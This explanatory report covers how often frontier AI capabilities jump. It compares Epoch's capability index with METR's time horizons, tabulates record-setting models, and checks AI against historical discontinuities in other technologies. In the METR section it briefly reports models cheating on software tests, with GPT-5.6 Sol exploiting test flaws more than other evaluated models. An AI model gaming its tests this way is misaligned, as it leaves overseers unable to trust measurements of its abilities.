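# How often AI capabilities jump, and what a year of steady progress tells a forecaster

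## How frontier AI progress is measured

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend a series of past test scores. The scores come from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build. New models appear every few weeks. Most score below the best existing model or slightly above it, but occasionally one scores much higher.

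Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score per model. In the twelve months to 1 September 2026, seven releases raised the best score on the index, none by more than 3.2 points. In September 2024, a single model had raised it by 6.6 points. Whether a forecaster should expect more small gains over the next twelve months or a large one is largely a matter of probability. It also depends on what a point on the index represents, how far to trust the index, and whether a different scale would also have shown only small gains over the past year.

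A release is any model that its developer makes public. The frontier is the best score that any release has reached up to a given date. A record is a release that raises the frontier, and a step is the amount by which it does so. A gap is the time between two successive events of the same kind, such as records. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July, so it was not a record. OpenAI's o1-mini set the next record on 12 September with 136.6, a step of 6.6 points after a gap of 84 days.

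A jump is a step larger than a threshold that the forecaster sets before seeing the scores, because a threshold chosen afterward could be set to give any number of jumps. With a threshold of 5 points, o1-mini's step counts as a jump, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's does not, since it was the third record since April to add only a little over one point. Drift is the progress that comes from small steps like this one.

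The frontier covers only released models, and companies hold some models back. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. The date of a jump is therefore the date a company chose to release a model. A developer that saves up several improvements for one release will produce a bigger step than one that releases them as they come.

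### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and each one is informative only for a while. As Epoch AI explains in its introduction to the method, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good model and an excellent one both score 100%, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model m a single capability, C. They give each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

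score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score levels off near 0% for models far below that point and near 100% for models far above it. The slope sets how quickly the score rises in the middle, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

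On this curve, the same difference in capability can produce a small or large difference in scores, depending on the test's difficulty. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a difference of ten percentage points between models released more than two years apart. On a test with the same slope but a difficulty midway between the two models' capabilities, the predicted scores would be 37% and 63%.

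Nobody can observe capabilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated all of them at once by least squares, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The fit does not use release dates or assume any trend over time, yet the estimated capabilities rise in a straight line.

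The formula does not determine the scale. Only the difference C − D matters, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Two values therefore have to be fixed by choice. The paper fixed the two WinoGrande values, while the ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point on the ECI is one twentieth of the distance between those two models. It has no other built-in meaning, so a model at 165 is not 10% better than a model at 150.

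Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single capability score is a simplification. Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A release that improves greatly in one skill but not in others may therefore raise the score only modestly.

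Epoch's table of 1 September 2026 gives a 90% interval for every score except the two anchors, which are exact by definition. The interval is about one point either way for GPT-5.1, whose score of 149.6 is close to the upper anchor. It widens further up the scale, to 2 or 3 points either way for most recent leading models and slightly more at the very top. Claude Fable 5 holds the last record in the table at 162.5, which is 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but its interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so it is unclear whether it is really the better model. The size of o1-mini's jump is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fixed 130 could be as small as 3 points or as large as 8.

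Epoch refits all its scores as new benchmarks and results come in, so the scores of old models change too. A comparison with the 2025 paper suggests how much this can matter. In that paper's fit, the distance from o1-mini to the larger o1 was 14% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. In the September 2026 table it is 30%, or 6.0 points. On the older proportions, o1's step would have been under 3 points, too small to count as a jump. (The paper lists the OpenAI models at their highest reasoning effort and the table does not specify a setting, so refitting may not explain the whole difference.) A step is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same edition, because subtracting across editions can create a jump or erase one.

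### METR's time horizon

The best-known alternative is easier to picture. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled professionals attempt software tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026, no usable timing exists and an expert's figure stands in, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. An AI agent then tries each task, normally six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

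log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β describe the model under test. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero. That gives log₂(t) = α/β, and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

This number describes how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long the AI works. The AI usually needs several times less time than a human. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

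Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary axis twelve centimetres tall, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above zero. METR therefore plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so going from 4 minutes to 40 takes up as much room as going from 40 to 400. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on such an axis. But equal ratios are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

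The larger problem is that the suite has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

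The human times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might cut the horizons of leading models by around 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Some models also cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The Decoder reports the model's estimated horizon as 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is scored, and METR endorses neither estimate.

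METR has since extended its task suite in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older suite. Because the new tasks create a new edition of the measure, joining their values to the old series risks the same false jumps as with the ECI.

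Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what the systems can do in real research. Longer tasks would not by themselves answer this objection. METR concedes part of the objection. Unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them.

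### How a straight line and a doubling fit together

Epoch finds that the ECI frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024. Newsroom America notes that the time horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

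The reason is in METR's formula. Human time enters it as a logarithm, so when β stays the same, each equal addition to a model's ability α multiplies its horizon by the same factor. Steady growth in ability then means exponential growth in the horizon. The exchange rate between the two scales is simple arithmetic. A doubling every four months is three doublings a year, and 14 points divided by three is about 4.7 points per doubling. If E is the ECI score, H the horizon, and E₀ and H₀ their starting values, then

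H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀) / 4.7).

Starting from GPT-5, with its score of 150 and Lee's figure of 3 hours, the two trends would run like this:

| Months after GPT-5 | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 154.7 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 159.3 | 12 hours |
| 12 | 164.0 | 24 hours |

Ho and colleagues provide a way to check the conversion between ECI points and time-horizon doublings without using dates. Across the models that appear in both datasets, they found that capability was closely related to the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Their fitted line implies one doubling for every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points when the units are rescaled to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A jump of 5 points therefore corresponds to slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon, and an error of 3 points on the ECI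 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6.

This holds on average but can fail badly for a single model. Lee reports that Opus 4.6 doubled the previous best time horizon, which GPT-5.2 had set only two months before. On the ECI, however, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, less than 2 points above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro, so it did not set a record. Part of the disagreement may be real, since METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks and the ECI is much broader, but part of it could easily be noise. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or the equivalent of 17 ECI points. Epoch's interval for the same model is 3.3 points wide. The two organisations construct their intervals differently, but the difference in width is so large that the ECI is almost certainly better for telling a jump from steady progress among the strongest models.

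## Counting the jumps and the gaps between them

A forecast of the next jump starts from a count of past jumps, which depends on the data series and the threshold for a jump. The ECI is the better series because METR's intervals for recent models are so wide. A threshold of 5 ECI points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so its meaning does not depend on which steps are in the list. The forecaster then lists the records, calculates the steps and gaps between them, and checks whether any large step came from the test rather than the model.

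### Counting by name

People often mark progress by the names of flagship models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-3 followed after 469 days, GPT-4 after another 1,020, GPT-5 after 877 and GPT-6 Astra after 392, on 3 September 2026. The average gap is 690 days, which suggests a new generation about every two years. These dates are debatable. For example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 until 5 November 2019, and counting from then cuts the first gap to 205 days.

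The bigger problem is that a model's name is a poor guide to how large a step it was. In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which had set the previous record two months earlier. The 24 points were gained over ten records, counting GPT-5's own, and three of the ten came from Anthropic and Google. Someone who switched directly from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August 2025 would have noticed a leap, but the largest step from one record to the next had come in September 2024, with a model that OpenAI had named o1-mini.

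A model with a new version number does not always set a record either. GPT-4.5 was 5 points below o1 when it came out in February 2025. Claude Opus 4 was 4 points below the frontier on its release, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points below. GPT-5.5 Pro, whose name suggests a mid-generation update, raised the frontier by more than GPT-5 had. OpenAI decides which model to call GPT-7, so forecasting when GPT-7 will arrive partly means predicting how OpenAI will name its models.

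### Counting by record

From GPT-4 onward, 18 models in the September table held the record, which makes 17 steps from one record to the next. The scores are nowhere near accurate to two decimals, but rounding them before calculating the steps would change some of the steps.

| Release date | Record | Company | ECI | Step | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – | – |
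| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 352 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 | 34 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | **6.64** | 84 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | **6.03** | 96 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 | 104 |
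| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 16 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 | 55 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 | 58 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 | 61 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 | 42 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 | 23 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 | 56 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 | 28 |
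| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 | 49 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 | 47 |

The median gap between records is 49 days and the mean is 70. The mean is higher mostly because GPT-4 led for 352 days. Epoch AI points out that no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months.

Two of the 17 steps, o1-mini's and o1's, are jumps. Together they account for 12.7 of the 36.3 points the frontier gained, or 35%. The other 15 steps averaged 1.6 points each and account for the remaining 65%, so most of the progress since GPT-4 has been drift.

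The gaps between jumps need more care than the gaps between records, because only one of them is complete: the 96 days between the two jumps. The table also covers 548 days before the first jump and 623 days after the second, up to 1 September 2026. These unfinished gaps are also evidence of how often jumps happen. A forecaster who ignored them would expect a jump every 96 days, or about 13 in the table's 1,267 days, far more than the two that occurred.

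### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds jumps quickly.

| Threshold | Number of steps | Share of the total gain | Gaps between these steps, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13 | 95% | 16 to 113 |
| 2 points | 8 | 77% | 23 to 120 |
| 3 points | 3 | 44% | 96 and 492 |
| 5 points | 2 | 35% | 96 |

With a threshold of 2 points, the forecaster counts eight jumps between September 2024 and April 2026, spaced 84 days apart on average. With a threshold of 5 points, there are only two, both in late 2024. Depending on the threshold, the same period could look like regular advances or a single burst followed by a long calm.

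No step in the table falls between 3.2 and 6.0 points, so any threshold in that range would pick out the same two models as the 5-point threshold. The count at 2 points is much more sensitive to small errors in the scores. GPT-5.2 Pro qualifies with a step of 2.01, while Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short with 1.96, and neither score is accurate to a tenth of a point.

Because of measurement error, the true number of jumps in late 2024 could be one rather than two, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The interval around o1-mini's score is wide enough that its step may have been as small as 3 points, but in that case o1's step was larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is 130 by definition, and o1's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so the two steps together came to at least 10.9 points, and one of them must have been larger than 5. Measurement error could also hide a jump elsewhere. For example,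 GPT-5.5 Pro's step of 3.2 points lies between two scores that are each uncertain by nearly 3.

A threshold for single releases can also miss a fast period. In the last three months of 2025, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro raised the frontier by a total of 5.1 points. If OpenAI and Google had released nothing until December, GPT-5.2 Pro would have counted as a jump, although the frontier would have ended the year at the same level. Forecasters who want to know where the frontier will be on a given date can avoid this problem by measuring the rise over fixed periods, but steps are better for those who care about being surprised by a single model.

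### Why the wait feels longer than the average gap

Suppose someone had picked a day at random between GPT-4's release and Claude Fable 5's, and asked how long the current record would last in total. The natural guess is the mean gap, 70 days. The right answer is about 149 days, because a long gap contains more days to land on. GPT-4's lead covers 30% of the whole period, although it is only one gap in 17. Statisticians call this length bias. If g stands for the length of each gap, the average length of the gap around a random day is

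Σg² / Σg = 176,381 / 1,183 ≈ 149 days.

A random day falls, on average, halfway through its gap, so the expected wait for the next record is half of 149 days, or about 75 days. That is longer than the mean gap between records, even though part of the current gap has already passed.

Nearly all of this bias comes from the year GPT-4 held the record. Without that year, the mean gap is 52 days, and a random day falls in a gap averaging 63 days. Since early 2024, records have come regularly enough that the bias hardly matters.

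It matters more for jumps. The table divides into stretches of 548, 96 and 623 days. Someone who started following AI on a random day in these years would have had only an 8% chance of starting in the 96-day stretch between o1-mini and o1. If they started in one of the two longer stretches, jumps would seem like something only other people saw, or something that used to happen. If they started in September 2024, they would have seen two in just over three months. Neither experience is a good guide to how often jumps happen.

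### How often each company releases a better model

The frontier combines the releases of several companies, so records could come more often because each company releases more often or because more companies compete. Release dates can help distinguish these explanations, so the table below gives each company's median gap between releases that raised its own best score, grouped by the year in which the gap ended.

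| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 days | 61 days | 49 days |
| Anthropic | 124 days | 75 days | 56 days |
| Google | 133 days | 68 days | 134 days |
| Frontier (all companies) | 62 days | 55 days | 48 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their models much more often over time. Anthropic's improvements came about four months apart in 2024 and about two months apart in 2026, with only 12 days between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Google sped up in 2025 and then slowed again, taking 175 days to go from Gemini 3.1 Pro to its next improvement, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The gaps between improvements at the frontier changed surprisingly little.

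The 2026 figures are probably too low, because they leave out gaps that had not ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but it scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so by 1 September OpenAI had gone 131 days without beating its own best score. That was longer than any such gap since GPT-4's. A company that seems to release a model every seven weeks can still go four months without a real improvement.

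Counting by company also turns up many more jumps. Between them, the three companies raised their own best scores by 5 points or more nine times:

| Company | Releases that raised its own best score by 5 points or more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini (7.6), o1 (6.0) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (5.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (7.5), Claude Opus 4.6 (5.0) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 (10.2) and again in September 2024 (5.5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.4), Gemini 3 Pro (7.2) |

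Only OpenAI's two jumps were also jumps at the frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Google's best score by 8.4 points but the frontier by only 2.0, because o1 had already scored nearly as high. Claude Opus 4.6 raised Anthropic's best score by 5 points without setting a record. Much of the seemingly smooth progress at the frontier comes from several companies catching up with one another in large, irregular steps. If one company got so far ahead that no other company set records, the frontier would move only when that company improved, and jumps could become more common even if no company improved faster.

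### Jumps that come from the test

A large step in a score may reflect a change in how the test was run. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles whose rules a model has to discover by playing. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the puzzle, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported two results for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the higher score.

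The same model's scores on the same day thus differed by 37 percentage points. Both results are real, and the second may be closer to what a customer would get, but a forecaster has to choose one harness and keep to it. The next leading model shows why. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives its verified scores as 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's. Fable 5.2 set a record by 16 points on the standard harness but fell slightly short of Astra when each model used its provider's harness (thezvi has Astra at 98.6% rather than 99.9%, but the order is the same). Comparing Astra's standard score with Fable 5.2's provider score would show a jump of 35 points, and the opposite mistake would show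 a fall of 21.

The scoring rule can create a jump even when nothing else about the test changes. Around 2022, researchers reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew larger, scoring near zero up to a certain size and much higher beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing marking was often the cause. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰:

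| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model's score can stay near zero and then shoot up even though the underlying skill rises steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden gains became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed abrupt gains occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

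Jason Wei, whose earlier work had popularised the idea of abrupt gains, replied in 2023 that people often need exact answers, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. All-or-nothing marking therefore explains many sudden gains but probably not all of them. This debate was about models of different sizes rather than successive releases, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

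Wei's point matters for forecasting because many real outcomes are all-or-nothing. For example, a program that is 95% correct may not run. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to complete a particular job should use a score for that job and expect success to come more suddenly than the ECI suggests. However, a sudden rise on one benchmark is weak evidence of a jump in general capability.

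Two of Anthropic's models illustrate the difference. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model page from the November 2026 edition of the index, lists a score of 156 for Opus 4.6 and 152 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the newer model scored 27% and the older one 5%. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they scored 79% and 77%. A forecaster would have reported a fivefold improvement from the mathematics results alone, but almost none from the coding results alone. The ECI combines many such curves, so one benchmark in the steep middle section of its curve has limited influence on the total.

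### How the count changes between editions

Epoch's refits of the ECI can also change the number of steps since GPT-4. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In a later 2026 edition from Epoch AI, the scores are 161.0 and 161.3, so Fable 5 is not a record. In the September table, Fable 5 is ahead again by 0.8 points and is the last record. However, a step this small hardly matters to a count of jumps.

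In an older edition from Epoch AI, which covers models from late 2021 to December 2025, GPT-4's release was itself a jump. GPT-4 is 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, from March 2022, in that edition. This jump is missing from the September table because its series of records begins with GPT-4, so there is no earlier record to compare it with. A forecaster who starts the series with a famous model has probably left out a jump, since the size of the improvement is part of what made the model famous.

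The same edition also misses o1-mini's jump, the largest in the September 2026 table. It gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024, so o1-mini set a record that September by only 4.1 points, below the threshold for a jump. The September 2026 table lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May version scored 127.2, and the version that scored 132.7 came out 12 days after o1-mini. The older edition appears to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

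Refits have also changed the size of more recent steps. In the 2026 edition that put Fable 5 second, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the frontier by 1.3 points in December 2025, but in the September table the step is 2.0 points. In the November edition, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's leading model of that date at 157 and Gemini 3 Pro, the previous record holder, at 153. Both figures are rounded, so the step is now between 3 and 5 points. A forecaster with a threshold of 3 points would have counted an extra jump because of a refit, even though the models had not changed.

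### The step of November 2026

Globaia, which runs a dashboard of AI trends, shows the index's frontier rising from 122 with GPT-4 to 174 with Fable 5.2, and refers to "the November jump". Fable 5.2's score is 11.5 points above the last record in the September table, 162.5, a gap nearly twice o1-mini's jump. But this comparison uses scores from two editions and skips every record between June and November.

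Within one edition the step is much smaller. Epoch's November model pages list the best score as 173, and thezvi gives the unrounded scores as 173.4 for Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in second place. Carbon was already out when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, so Fable 5.2 raised the frontier by 3.6 points, below the 5-point threshold for a jump. It may not be the largest step since o1, because OpenAI's step in December 2025 could be bigger in the same edition.

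The dashboard's 122 for GPT-4 also needs checking before anyone treats it as a new score. Epoch's September table lists two versions of GPT-4, one from March 2023 at 126.2 and one from June 2023 at 121.9. The dashboard's figure matches the June version but carries the March date, so it may reflect a mix-up of versions rather than a refit. If 121.9 is the right score for GPT-4, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that the table dates to January 2024 set a record by 4.1 points, the third-largest step in the series, but if 126.2 is right, it set no record.

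The dashboard provides a rough check on how many records the simple subtraction skips. By its count, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. The September table shows nine such changes up to Fable 5. If the refit left those nine in place, at least three more records were set in the 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or about one every 51 days, close to the earlier median of 49.

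Fable 5.2's step is the last of these. In the November edition, 13 points separate OpenAI's model of December 2025 from Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra all came out between them. One of the steps among them could have reached 5 points after the refit, even though none up to Fable 5 did in September. The size of the last step is also uncertain. If the errors are similar to those at the top of the September table, about 3 points either way on each score, Fable 5.2 could have improved on Carbon by more than 5 points or by almost nothing.

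## How often other technologies jump

Two jumps in three and a half years are too few to establish a rate, so a forecaster can also check how often jumps happened in a reference class, a set of comparable cases whose outcomes are known. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It first asked how likely a big jump would be in a technology it knew nothing in particular about, then whether AI is different. It concluded that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, at least on measures people naturally care about.

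Jumps can look more or less rare depending on which technologies someone examines and what counts as a jump. AI Impacts examined famous inventions, from pyramids to nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2026 use far larger collections of contest entries, scientific results and electronic parts.

### Measuring a jump in years

The height of a building and the speed of a message have no common unit, so AI Impacts converts every advance into years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, the size of a discontinuity is the time that the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the time that actually passed:

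discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier rate − years since the old record.

AI Impacts calls a result of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one. It also calls a discontinuity robust if one of its researchers judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. A discontinuity measured against a best-fit line through a few scattered records may be large but not robust.

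Superconductors make a good worked example. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold, and physicists have spent a century looking for ones that work at higher temperatures. The figures in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* put the record at around 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and 35 K in 1986, an average gain of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached 93 K. That gives

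(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

Another ceramic reached 105 K later in 1987, a gain of 12 K. How many years of earlier progress that equals depends heavily on the rate used. At 0.41 K a year, it equals 29 years. AI Impacts counts it as 10 years, which is what the formula gives if the average since 1911 includes the 93 K record. At 5.7 K a year, the group's figure for 1986 onward, it equals only two years and would not count as a discontinuity.

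The fast period did not last either. The record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993 and stood until physicists at the University of Houston achieved 151 K in 2026 (James 2026, *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*). The record rose by 14 K a year for seven years, then by about 0.5 K a year for the next 33, close to the old pace. (AI Impacts' 5.7 K is an average up to 2015, and its last material, hydrogen sulphide, needs enormous pressure.) Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and a forecaster cannot use it to predict how long the new pace will last.

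### Ten large jumps and how AI Impacts found them

AI Impacts measured 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's post also gives the number as 37). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and YBa₂Cu₃O₇. The bridge beat the previous record span by more than 500 metres, while Korzekwa (2020) calculates that the record had been growing by 3.8 metres a year. Five more events produced moderate robust discontinuities, and another 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much.

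Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, these discontinuities made up 1.4% of a trend's new data points but 14% of its total progress. The average rate was one per thousand years per trend, though AI Impacts warns that such rates depend heavily on how many sparsely recorded millennia a series includes.

None of these percentages applies to technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity. The group acknowledges that this heavily skews the sample and treats its rates as a loose upper bound.

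A little arithmetic shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a trend with a large jump is k times as likely to end up in the sample as a trend without one. The odds of a jump in the sample are then k times the odds among all trends. AI Impacts' sample has 12 trends with a large robust jump and 26 without, so the share among all trends would be:

| How much likelier a trend with a jump is to enter the sample (k) | Share of all trends with a large robust jump |
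|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 32% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.5% |

Nobody knows k. It would be high if people were good at remembering abrupt progress, but the investigation suggests they are only moderately good at it. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. Grace writes that many suggested jumps turned out not to be discontinuous, and that the group found other discontinuities where it was not especially looking.

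Nuño Sempere, who also contributed cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid the problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies that he considered roughly a random selection. Between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) showed a big discontinuity, depending on how he classified the doubtful cases. For technologies that ever showed one, he estimated a chance of about 1% a year. His range would imply a k between 1.5 and 5 if his "big" meant the same as AI Impacts' "large and robust", but the definitions probably differ.

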